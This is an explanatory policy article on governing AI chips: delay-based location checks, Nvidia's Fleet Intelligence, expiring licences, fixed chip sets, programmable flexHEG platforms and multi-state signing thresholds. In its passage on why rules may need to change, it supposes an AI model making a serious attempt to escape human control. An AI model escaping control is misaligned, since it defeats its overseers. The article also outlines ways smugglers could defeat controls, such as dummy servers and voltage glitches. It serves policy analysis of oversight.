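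In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay, partly because inspectors have to travel to every site, while a server can query a chip anywhere in the world.

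CSET describes the cost of a system based on signal delay as "feasible but non-trivial", but other estimates are low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who draw on the same work, estimate that a system at scale would cost more, with under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* values 1,700 advanced chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, even the most expensive landmark network would cost about as much per year as 500 chips. By one estimate that Tavenner cites, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

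These figures don't include investigations, which CSET's conclusions depend on. CSET concludes that location verification would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its limitations have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up the leads. It also recommends that regulators let companies choose their own methods at first, then decide after a trial period whether to prescribe one.

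Avellar and Grunewald rate "random return requests" as highly effective. An official would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. CSET, however, found that mail-in inspections fell short on security, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might move a genuine serial number onto another chip or send in a replica.

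This trick can also fool physical inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for the missing machines during inspections. A delay check would probably have exposed the dummies, because they cannot sign a landmark's random number. Inspections can reveal tampering that a delay check would miss, so it makes sense to use both.

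Someone also has to act on the results. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, can investigate a suspicious reading, but only if it knows where the chip is meant to be. CSET recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands several times. CSET also recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

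### What Fleet Intelligence does

In Nvidia's version, the company that sells the chips also runs the monitoring service. Nvidia originally presented the software as an opt-in tool for customers who manage large numbers of GPUs. It said customers would install it to monitor use, configuration and errors, so that they could spot power surges, overheating or faulty connections. A small program on each server sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud. An attestation service then checks cryptographically that the GPUs are what they appear to be.

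Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has said it is developing location checks based on communication delays between chips and its own servers, and that these will appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia now describes its Fleet Intelligence tool as a means "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool's records support BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to check some customers' sites after delivery.

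Converge Digest reports Nvidia's assurances that the software only reads data, contains no kill switch or backdoor, and cannot change a GPU's settings. The program on the server is open source, or is due to be, which should let customers check at least what it collects and sends.

The reliability of location verification as evidence is less certain. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a press account of CSET's study that puts the accuracy of delay-based checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond in fibre. That is precise enough to identify a country in most cases, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. The same account says that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and that Nvidia supports the necessary attestation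 only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Older chips such as the H100, which smugglers can also sell, would then be outside the scheme.

Nvidia has not said when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News describes it as a condition of buying. If so, Nvidia can pressure a customer by withholding the next delivery, without any control over the chips already installed.

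### Why licences expire

An operating licence goes further than a location check because it determines whether the chip runs at all. Petrie points out that the alternative, a remote "off" signal, can't be sent reliably to a chip in an unknown location. A smuggler could block the signal by keeping the chip offline or behind shielding.

A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless it receives fresh permission, so a smuggler who cuts off its communication causes it to shut down when the licence expires. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep pressing for the train to move.

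An ordinary network failure can also stop an honest owner's chips. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and planning emergency routes, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site. A longer licence is safer for honest owners but gives a thief more time to use stolen chips. In his earlier firmware design, the example licence of 10^15 clock cycles would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second.

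The mechanism takes in a signed licence and either lets the chip continue or halts it. It doesn't measure the chip's location or examine its work. The authorising body has to use other evidence to decide whether the owner deserves a renewal, and the chip carries out that decision automatically.

### One lock or thousands

Petrie's two licensing designs serve the same purpose with different tradeoffs. The 2024 firmware version was meant to be quick to deploy. It needs secure boot, rollback protection, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. Public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three, so a manufacturer might be able to add licensing to existing chips within a year.

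Its security depends on very few components, though. A single voltage glitch might skip the licence check and unlock the whole chip. The equipment may be expensive, and the attack might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, but an attacker only has to defeat the mechanism at one point.

The embedded off-switch of 2025 uses thousands of security blocks to avoid a single point of failure. One block might control a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. If an attacker leaves some of the blocks in place, parts of the chip stop working and its calculations are wrong.

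Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling any one block without damaging the circuit around it. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and each attempt is independent, the chance of disabling them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. To unlock many chips, the attacker would need a success rate well above 99 per cent on each block.

The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that the blocks are independent, since a flaw in the design or the cryptography would affect every identical block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several types of block in each chip. Some would use different signature methods, including ones that should withstand quantum computers. Others would use no cryptography and rely on a long list of secret digits shared in advance with the authorising body. The main type needs only a public key to check a licence, so it stores no secret, and an attacker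 who reads the whole circuit learns nothing useful.

This extra security requires new chips, so the design cannot help with those already sold. The authorising body would also have to issue a very large number of licences. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Officials could not consider each one, so software would issue them under a general policy. A change in that policy could stop a large number of chips within days.

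### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set in 2024 alongside licensing. A chip in a fixed set can exchange data at full speed only with a designated group of other chips, and communicates slowly with anything outside the group. Like the communication limits that MIRI tested, this hinders training large models far more than using them.

A chip has to identify the other members of its set. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted connections to verify which accelerators are linked and, if the risks justify it, to limit their number. For instance, each chip could check its neighbours' signatures at start-up and open a fast connection only to those on its list. The inputs are the neighbours' identities and the traffic between them, and the output is a fast or slow connection. Nobody has to receive a report or make a decision while the chips are running.

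The effect on a large training run could be severe. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, and real training runs achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a set of 256 chips would perform about 10^17 operations per second and take more than 30 years to reach 10^26 operations, a total that appears in some AI regulations.

The owner would try to combine several sets of chips to train a model. Suppose each set can exchange only one gigabyte per second with the outside. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is 2,000 gigabytes and would take 33 minutes to send. If training needs 100,000 updates, the transfers alone would take more than six years. The same connection could still carry answers to a very large number of users, because text takes up so little space.

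This protection weakens if the sets need to communicate less often. Some training methods for scattered clusters let each cluster work alone for a while before combining results. If the sets in this example exchanged updates once every 100 steps, the transfers would take about 23 days instead of six years. The resulting model might be somewhat worse than one trained with constant communication, but a developer with no other option might accept that. The limit doesn't affect work that divides into independent pieces, such as running copies of a finished model.

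Fixed sets would be most useful where export rules allow small shipments but not large clusters. Rebuilding.tech describes a US licence exception that let each firm in certain countries receive up to 1,700 advanced chips a year, with no national limit. Smugglers could set up shell companies for a few thousand dollars each and pool their allowances. With ten companies, they could assemble 17,000 chips, but if each shipment consisted of fixed sets, the smugglers could not connect all the chips into one fast cluster.

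Despite the name, membership might have to change in practice. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a set of 256 chips would lose about one a year. Unless someone has the authority to admit replacements, the set will slowly shrink.

### Narrow in what sense?

A "purpose-bound" mechanism is narrow in the number of jobs its hardware can do. A mechanism can also be narrow because it reveals little about the owner, or because it gives whoever controls it little power over the owner. It can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others.

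| Mechanism | Function | Data it reveals | Power it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple delay check | Limits how far the chip can be from a landmark | A signed reply and its timing | None over the chip |
| Fleet Intelligence | Monitors equipment, confirms identity and supports location checks | Use, configuration, errors and other readings | None over the chip; Nvidia can set conditions of sale |
| Operating licence | Checks for a valid permission | Very little | Can stop the chip |
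| Fixed set | Limits which chips can connect at full speed | The identities of neighbouring chips, which can stay inside the cluster | Limits cluster size; some influence through replacements |
| Licence tied to location | Checks location and permission | A signed reply and its timing | Can stop the chip |

The operating licence is the clearest example of a narrow function that gives broad power. The chip only checks a signature, and the authorising body decides when to give one. CNAS already gives two reasons for refusing a renewal, which are that the owner obtained the chip in breach of an export agreement or that the user will not take part in a legally required verification process. Nothing in the circuit would prevent the authorising body from adding a third, such as a trade dispute or an unpaid tax bill. One of Petrie's security goals is that nobody should be able to exploit the blocks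 to halt legitimate use. This protects the owner from attackers, but not from an authorising body that changes its definition of legitimate use.

Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip, but it collects far more than the chip's location, including memory traffic and power consumption, which can give clues about the type of work the chip is doing. A regulator needs neither to know whether a GPU is still in Malaysia. A delay check alone reveals nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip, as a proponent quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues, but other software that a company delivers with the check might. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see any of the data outside audits.

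Combining two narrow mechanisms can produce a broad one. O'Gara and colleagues discuss geolocking, in which a chip stops working in a prohibited place. They suggest that governments might be more willing to allow sales to countries where smuggling is a concern if they could deactivate smuggled chips. But a chip that stops when it cannot prove its location needs replies from the landmarks to keep running. The landmarks' operators can therefore stop it by not replying, and a cable fault can stop it by accident. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks but not geolocking. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing.

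Among the mechanisms that restrict a chip, the fixed set probably gives the least power to whoever controls it. Once the chips have left the factory, nobody needs to approve their continued use, and an authority that turned hostile could do little except refuse replacements. The owner of a 256-chip set would then lose about six chips in five years. However, a government that discovered a serious violation could not use the mechanism to respond.

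The same distinctions apply to programmable platforms. A flexHEG that only verifies has a very broad function, but it may reveal little and it cannot stop the chip. An owner who mainly fears a remote shutdown could reasonably prefer it to a tiny circuit that only checks licences.

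## What does the ability to change the rules gain?

An AI chip installed in 2027 may still be training leading models in 2031. Whoever specifies its governance functions has to guess which risks will matter by then, how developers will build their models, and what governments will have agreed on. A programmable platform lets them leave some of those decisions until after the chip is installed.

Petrie and colleagues start from uncertainty about four risks: malicious groups using AI to build weapons, systems escaping human control, armies rushing unreliable AI into service, and one state gaining a decisive lead over its rivals. Different risks require different hardware mechanisms. Location checks would make it harder for a terrorist group to obtain chips, while limits on training computation would help address loss of control. They call all four risks speculative to some degree, which is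 a good reason not to design a chip around any one of them. The Institute for Progress lists "flexibility and generality" among its requirements for similar reasons, and wants chips to be updatable after deployment partly so that engineers can patch security flaws.

The second argument is that an installed platform could serve an agreement negotiated only after the chips were sold. In the path Petrie and colleagues sketch, the United States first requires secure, verifiable hardware in foreign data centres that run export-controlled models. Later, perhaps after a model makes a serious attempt to escape human control, the major powers want proof that nobody is starting a very large training run. They use the hardware already installed as a stopgap and begin work on something better. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) makes the related point that a government needs largely the same infrastructure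 to slow or steer AI development as to halt it.

Updates can also improve checks on past activity. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a device could keep its usage logs and scan them again whenever it receives a better classifier. A developer who disguised a forbidden training run well enough to pass one scan could still be caught by a later one. This only works if the logs contain the data the new classifier needs.

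### How long new chips take

Without a platform, a new objective may need new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in mechanisms, made up of 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years in which the older chips would remain useful for frontier development. The 1-to-4-year range is a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, although some sources put a major architecture change at about three years.

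The second part has better data. The research institute Epoch AI measured how long each commercial chip design stayed in frontier use, from its release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest at the time. The median was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 years for the five most recent ones it could include, starting with Nvidia's V100. Petrie and Aarne's range runs between the same two figures, so it seems to show the gap between two medians, not the full spread of lifespans. Individual lifespans among the five newer designs ran from 2.3 to 4.5 years, which would make the total 3.3 to 8.5 years.

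New chips replace old ones faster in sales than in use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Nvidia's Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 within about a year, and one Blackwell chip, the B300, came to account for most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If that growth continued and every chip sold from a certain day carried a new mechanism, the older chips' share of total computing power would fall to 43 per cent after one year, 19 per cent after two and 8 per cent after three.

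A small share can still be a lot of chips. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. At the 40 per cent efficiency typical of training runs, about 32,000 H100s, or roughly 0.2 per cent of that stock, could perform 10^26 operations in three months. The newer data therefore do not much change the estimate of the delay, but a government that needs nearly complete coverage would have to wait longer, or find and register the old chips.

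The same delay applies to the first programmable platform. Its advantage begins with the second rule, which might require new hardware in a purpose-bound design but only an update on the platform. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. They thought a retrofit or firmware version might be in use within 2 to 4 years if it proved easy to integrate. No complete system exists in late 2026, so much of that construction will probably go ahead without one.

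### An operation limit four years later

Suppose a chip contains a counter that stops any training run at 10^26 operations, and nobody can alter the number. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every *h* months, then after *m* months the limit admits models that would once have taken

10^26 × 2^(*m*/*h*) operations.

If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years. A developer could then stay within a limit of 10^26 operations and still train a model that once needed 6.4 × 10^27.

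The eight-month figure is a historical estimate from 2024, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates as a 2.83-fold improvement each year. Newer central estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

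Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is the average for three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained in a consistent way. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The three families gave quite different values of *k*, so the possible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

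Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike most estimates, it tries to account for post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its higher figure by subjectively weighting different capability levels.

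| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | What 10^26 operations match after four years | Limit that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^29 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 10^30 | 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

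On the tenfold estimate, the multiplier is 10,000 instead of 64.

A fixed limit might erode more slowly than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. Because developers were also using more computation every year, part of the measured progress came from that growth, and a developer held at 10^26 operations would not get that part. From the same data, Epoch AI derives an improvement of 2.23-fold a year, which would make the multiplier about 25. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and their results were extrapolated to 10^23, so this figure is uncertain too.

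The limit might also need to rise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 operations already, and that the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a regulator who wanted to inspect only the leading models would have to raise the limit about 625-fold over four years. Aarne and Petrie favour a limit that rises in this way. They expect developers with the most computation to stay ahead, and to use their better models to build defences against whatever smaller developers can do. Some governments may instead decide that a certain capability is dangerous no matter who is ahead and lower the limit, so a chip designer can't know which way it will move.

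If governments do keep lowering the limit, it eventually becomes too low to enforce. Eight H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about five weeks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), using a more modest estimate of progress, gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 but would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors have to monitor ever smaller clusters. Barnett expects limits on computation to fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card becomes enough to train a dangerous model, so he would also restrict some AI research. A new rule set can lower the limit only on devices that carry the platform, so it would not affect a gaming PC without it.

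### Testing the case on American chip policy

US export policy has changed often enough to test what the ability to change the rules gains. The controls of October 2022 still allowed Nvidia to sell modified chips to China. In October 2023 the government rewrote its definition of a controlled chip. Aarne and Petrie judge that the new definition covered the relevant chips, because smuggling then replaced legal workarounds.

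In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the chip controls to much of the world and added controls on model weights. The framework capped chip imports by a middle tier of countries and included the exception for up to 1,700 advanced chips per firm. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework.

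US policy on chip sales to China tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. That summer it agreed to grant them in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department moved from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review of such sales.

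No exported chip had a programmable platform during these years, so the comparison has to be hypothetical. Suppose Nvidia had already been selling chips with each kind of mechanism in January 2025.

A fixed set of permitted neighbours would have done worst. After May, a firm in a middle-tier country could have had permission for a large cluster but still owned chips that could not work together at full speed. Nvidia could have lifted the restriction with an update if the list was in firmware, but if it was in the circuitry, the restriction would have lasted as long as the chips.

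The delay check would have remained useful through every rule change, since officials still wanted to know where chips were. Once some H200s could lawfully go to China, however, a reading from Shanghai would no longer have proved a violation. An investigator would have had to look up whether that particular chip had a licence, which would have required a change to a database but not to the chip. A geolocked chip with China permanently on its forbidden list would not have run for a lawful buyer there.

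Operating licences would have adapted just as easily. The authorising body could have started issuing them to newly approved customers on the day the policy changed.

Speed controls would have had mixed results. The 2023 definition relied on measures of computing performance, but the April 2025 requirement for the H20 also covered chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed. A mechanism that could only cap arithmetic would not have addressed these new criteria. The memory controls that Ma, Forzani and colleagues simulated might have brought a chip under the new bandwidth limit if the chip had included them.

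The framework's rules on model weights are the best example of rules that needed a platform. Petrie and colleagues describe a requirement that certain data centres in middle-tier countries let users reach the weights of controlled models only through a "narrow, well-defined API", a restricted software connection. A flexHEG with an interlock could have enforced this requirement from its planned start in 2026 and dropped it if the law changed. A single-purpose circuit for the same job would have lost its legal function in May 2025, although developers would still have wanted protection against theft.

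On this record, the mechanisms that handled the rule changes best were those that left the policy decision outside the chip, and two of them were purpose-bound. Most of the changes concerned who could buy which chip, and an exporter can apply such a rule at the point of sale. A general-purpose processor would have helped mainly with conditions on use after delivery. However, any hardware designed for one particular policy may arrive too late. The framework was withdrawn four months after it was announced. If a manufacturer had begun work on a dedicated circuit at the announcement and finished in the minimum of one year, the circuit would have been ready about eight months after the withdrawal.

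A platform can adapt to policy changes once it is installed, but those changes can also remove the reason to install it. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues named US export controls, including the framework, and demand for better protection of models as the two main forces that might lead to funding for early versions of flexHEG. The US withdrew the framework a month later.

### What a narrow design can match

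A purpose-bound counter could read its limit from a signed settings file, so the limit could change from 10^26 to 10^24 or 10^28 without new circuitry. Petrie and Aarne themselves distinguish changing a parameter within a set range from updating the whole system, and suggest that parameter changes could need fewer approvals. The 64-fold example is therefore an argument against fixing numbers in hardware, and a much weaker one against narrow mechanisms in general.

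Adjustable settings stop helping when the quantity they limit becomes a poor measure of capability. Barnett points to inference scaling, in which a model becomes more capable by working longer on each problem after training. Adjusting a limit on training computation doesn't restrict this. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training computation. A simple counter would record only the smaller model's training. FlexHEG's operation log could also include the larger model's training, if that took place on covered devices, and a later rule set could add conditions on how long a model may run.

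An update cannot add a missing sensor, so a platform built with few sensors to save money may in practice be hardly more adaptable than a location check with a changeable list of regions.

Narrow mechanisms are also further along, since Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in use. Waiting for something more general is risky because some developments are hard to reverse. Barnett warns that if large numbers of chips spread to unknown places, governments may never find them all. He recommends putting always-on location mechanisms in the next generation of chips, though he also wants research on more general monitoring. If the chips spread first, a platform that arrives in 2031 will have fewer of them to govern.

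### The slow parts of an update

Sending new code to a device takes minutes, but writing it can take years of work. Petrie and Aarne estimate about four person-years for basic checks, such as how many accelerators worked together, and ten or more to explore sophisticated ones. These estimates are for a first version and exclude the language and tools for describing workloads. Petrie and colleagues concede that keeping the checks up to date as AI changes may also be expensive and slow.

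Mixture-of-experts models would need a new checker under one of flexHEG's possible methods, in which the developer declares the entire computation in advance and the guarantee processor confirms that the accelerator followed it. That method suits a model that performs the same steps every time, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of data to different parts of the network depending on its content, so the developer can't list every step in advance. Engineers would have to switch to a method in which each operation is declared as it happens, then test the new checker against developers trying to fool it. An update could deliver the new checker, which would be impossible with a fixed circuit, but it wouldn't speed up the research. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will reduce the cost of that work. Those tools have improved a great deal since April 2025, though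 rival governments would still need time to convince themselves that the new code was sound.

Agreement between governments may take longer still. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate continually which chips need flexHEG and how large a cluster may be without it. A signed update can't settle these questions, because a country that makes its own chips could leave the device out. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. Negotiations on the first treaty began in 1982 and ended in 1991. At that pace, manufacturers could design a purpose-built chip and replace most of the old ones before the diplomats had finished. The platform would save the most time if a sudden scare produced an agreement within months, because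 replacing the hardware would then take longer than negotiating.

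## Who can change the rules, and can their power be limited?

On an ordinary phone, the manufacturer alone can sign new firmware. Petrie and Aarne propose a *k* of *n* scheme for flexHEG, in which *n* parties hold signing keys and the guarantee processor installs an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it.

The check can be written in a few dozen lines of code. The processor hashes the new firmware and goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from a party not on its list and any second signature from the same party. It checks the rest against its stored public keys and accepts the firmware once it has counted *k* valid signatures. Aarne and Petrie expect the signatories to be major states or groups of states, whose public keys the manufacturer would load during assembly.

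The scheme fails if anyone else can still sign firmware. A chip's designer normally keeps the power to sign firmware for its products, so a government that could pressure the designer could get new firmware signed without any votes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests that the parties need a secure way to revoke the designer's key.

### Five signatories

Suppose *n* states, say five, hold one key each, and an update needs *k* signatures. The smallest group that can block an update has *n* − *k* + 1 members, because their refusal leaves only *k* − 1 states to sign.

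| Signatures required (*k*) | States needed to impose a rule | States needed to block one | Keys that can be lost before updates become impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one too low, because that many signatories can refuse without blocking an update. When *n* is 5 and *k* is 4, for example, *n* − *k* is 1, but if one state refuses, the other four can still pass the update.

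With *k* = 3, three states can impose rules on the other two. Aarne and Petrie's example is a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one country. The majority might want to punish that country in a political dispute, or force it to share its technology.

With *k* = 5, no state can be outvoted, but the signatory least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be, and every change takes longer to agree on. Each state can also veto repairs. A state that discovered a flaw in the devices could use it to escape the rules and then refuse to sign the patch, while its rivals remained bound.

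Requiring four signatures prevents any single state from vetoing a change, but it also means any state can be outvoted. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, though they say some might accept a supermajority as protection against one country becoming too powerful. States would be more likely to agree if none of them knew which would be outvoted.

Signatories need not have equal numbers of votes. Suppose an update needs nine of ten votes, and three major powers have two votes each while four smaller states have one each. Any major power could then block an update alone, but it would take two of the smaller states to do so. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could instead act as a single signatory.

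### Changing the threshold and the signatories

Different changes can require different numbers of signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold for settings, so the five states might require four signatures for new firmware but only three to move a training limit between 10^25 and 10^27 operations.

The lower threshold is safe in this case because the device can check that the new number is within the range. It can't check that a security patch is only a patch, because patches and new rules are both code. If three signatures were enough for a patch, three signers could install any code by labelling it a patch.

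An update can also change the list of signatories or the number of signatures required. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". One government or a small group could therefore start the scheme and later share control with others without replacing any hardware.

Control could also pass to fewer states. If any three of the five states can replace the firmware, they can install a version that removes the other two from the list. A veto over new rules therefore gives a state little protection unless changing the list requires at least as many signatures as changing the rules. But a very high threshold is fragile. If all five must sign and one loses its key, the other four cannot authorise a replacement.

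In their 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues listed stolen or deleted keys and the effects of changing the voters among the questions for future research. In 2026, Ansari found similar gaps in a related idea, which would require several governments to jointly approve large training runs. He rated it "speculative", the lowest of his four grades, because nobody had built a prototype. It was also unclear how to manage the keys, choose the signatories, or proceed if one of them failed to respond. No institution exists to control the keys, although counting signatures is routine engineering.

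### Why the old rules have to expire

An owner who wants to do something the new rules forbid has no reason to install them. Other states could demand proof that the new version is running, but an owner might install it, provide the proof and then return to the old version. Rollback protection prevents this, but a state could still delay its own update until its rivals had installed theirs, and then be the only one able to break the new rules.

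Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip require an expiring operating licence that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. The guarantee processor stops the accelerator if the licence runs out or the firmware is too old. Aarne and Petrie also describe a simpler arrangement in which each update contains its own expiry date.

If the period is three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. A shorter period reduces this delay but makes more work for data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with about a month, so that the signatories can quickly fix early bugs, and lengthening the period as the firmware becomes more reliable.

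The device also needs a trustworthy way to measure time. If it only counts the chip's clock cycles, an owner could leave the chip idle and save up its allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports as a possible safeguard.

If the rules expire, the power to block an update is also the power to shut down everyone's chips. Refusing to sign new rules would otherwise only keep the current ones in force, but once those expire without a replacement, every device locks down. If all five states must sign, one can cause this by doing nothing. If four must sign, it takes two states, and if three must sign, it takes three.

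A signatory could threaten not to sign in order to extract concessions unrelated to AI. Its own chips would normally stop too, so carrying out the threat would hurt it as well. Aarne and Petrie are most concerned about a state that has already found a way around the mechanism on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Some governments might want this veto, arguing that if advanced AI could endanger everyone, its development should continue only while all the major powers consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more practical if the rules could distinguish chips used for research from those that run finished models. A deadlock would then halt research without interrupting existing services.

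The interim report also proposes a milder form of pressure, in which outdated devices keep running but up-to-date ones will not work with them. For example, an updated device might not send a frontier model to an outdated one. Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether this would persuade enough owners to update. The pressure would have little effect on a state with enough outdated chips to form a large cluster of its own.

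### Extending the rules during a deadlock

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy for the shutdown threat is to require fewer signatures to renew the current rules than to adopt new ones. For example, a new rule set might need signatures from all five states, while three could renew the existing one.

If an extension needs *e* signatures, a shutdown requires *n* − *e* + 1 states to refuse. A low *e* therefore protects against blackmail but makes another kind of abuse easier. Suppose all five states learn of a new danger and sign stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

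| Signatures needed for an extension (*e*) | States that must refuse to cause a shutdown | States needed to extend the old rules secretly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to six, or *n* + 1 in general, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With five states, requiring three signatures balances the two risks. The choice is more uncomfortable with only three signatories, because if two must agree to an extension, any two can threaten the third with a shutdown.

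Instead of raising *e*, the states could require chips to prove which firmware they are running, with rollback protection to stop them from returning to earlier firmware. A state might then cheat by claiming that some of its chips had been lost in transit and running them in a secret data centre.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside its own guarantee processor. This device would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed, and would not sign two versions that could be in force at the same time. It could also help a state prove that it had not signed something, which is otherwise difficult. Aarne and Petrie think such proof would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. They leave the details of both ideas to later work.

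Serial numbers cannot prevent two separate groups from approving conflicting rules. If new rules need three signatures and an extension needs two, three of five states could adopt new rules while the other two extended the old ones. Both versions would be valid, and no state would have signed twice. To prevent this, *k* + *e* must be greater than *n*, where *k* is the number of signatures needed for an update, *e* is the number needed for an extension, and *n* is the number of states. Any group large enough to pass an update would then share at least one member with any group large enough to extend the old rules. With five states, an extension would need at least three signatures if *k* is 3, two if *k* is 4, and one if *k* is 5.

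### A guaranteed baseline of computation

Voting rules offer no protection when the states whose votes are required all agree. Together they could sign an update that forces every chip to report on its owner's work, or one that blocks a company they dislike. Some protections therefore have to apply even against a full quorum.

A baseline rule set defines the minimum computation that the device always allows. When the current rules expire, the device falls back to the baseline instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights. In the 2024 version, owners could also return to the baseline at will, and so escape any later rule if they gave up large-scale work.

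The baseline could permit any computation on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world. It could also permit specific workloads that an authority has signed as safe, such as a particular model running with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation. If most popular models had this approval, many companies could serve their customers without needing an operating licence.

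The baseline would prevent a complete shutdown and stop the signatories from banning small models everywhere. It would also weaken the threat of blackmail, because a deadlock would no longer stop every chip. A state without a veto might be more willing to join, since it could fall back to the baseline if it disliked a new rule. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

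The main drawback is that mistakes are hard to repair. Nobody can force owners to update the baseline, so owners who want to exploit a loophole can keep it open on their devices. Approving specific workloads carries a similar risk, because a model's dangers may only become clear long after its release. If each state could approve its own workloads, it could also exempt itself from the international rules.

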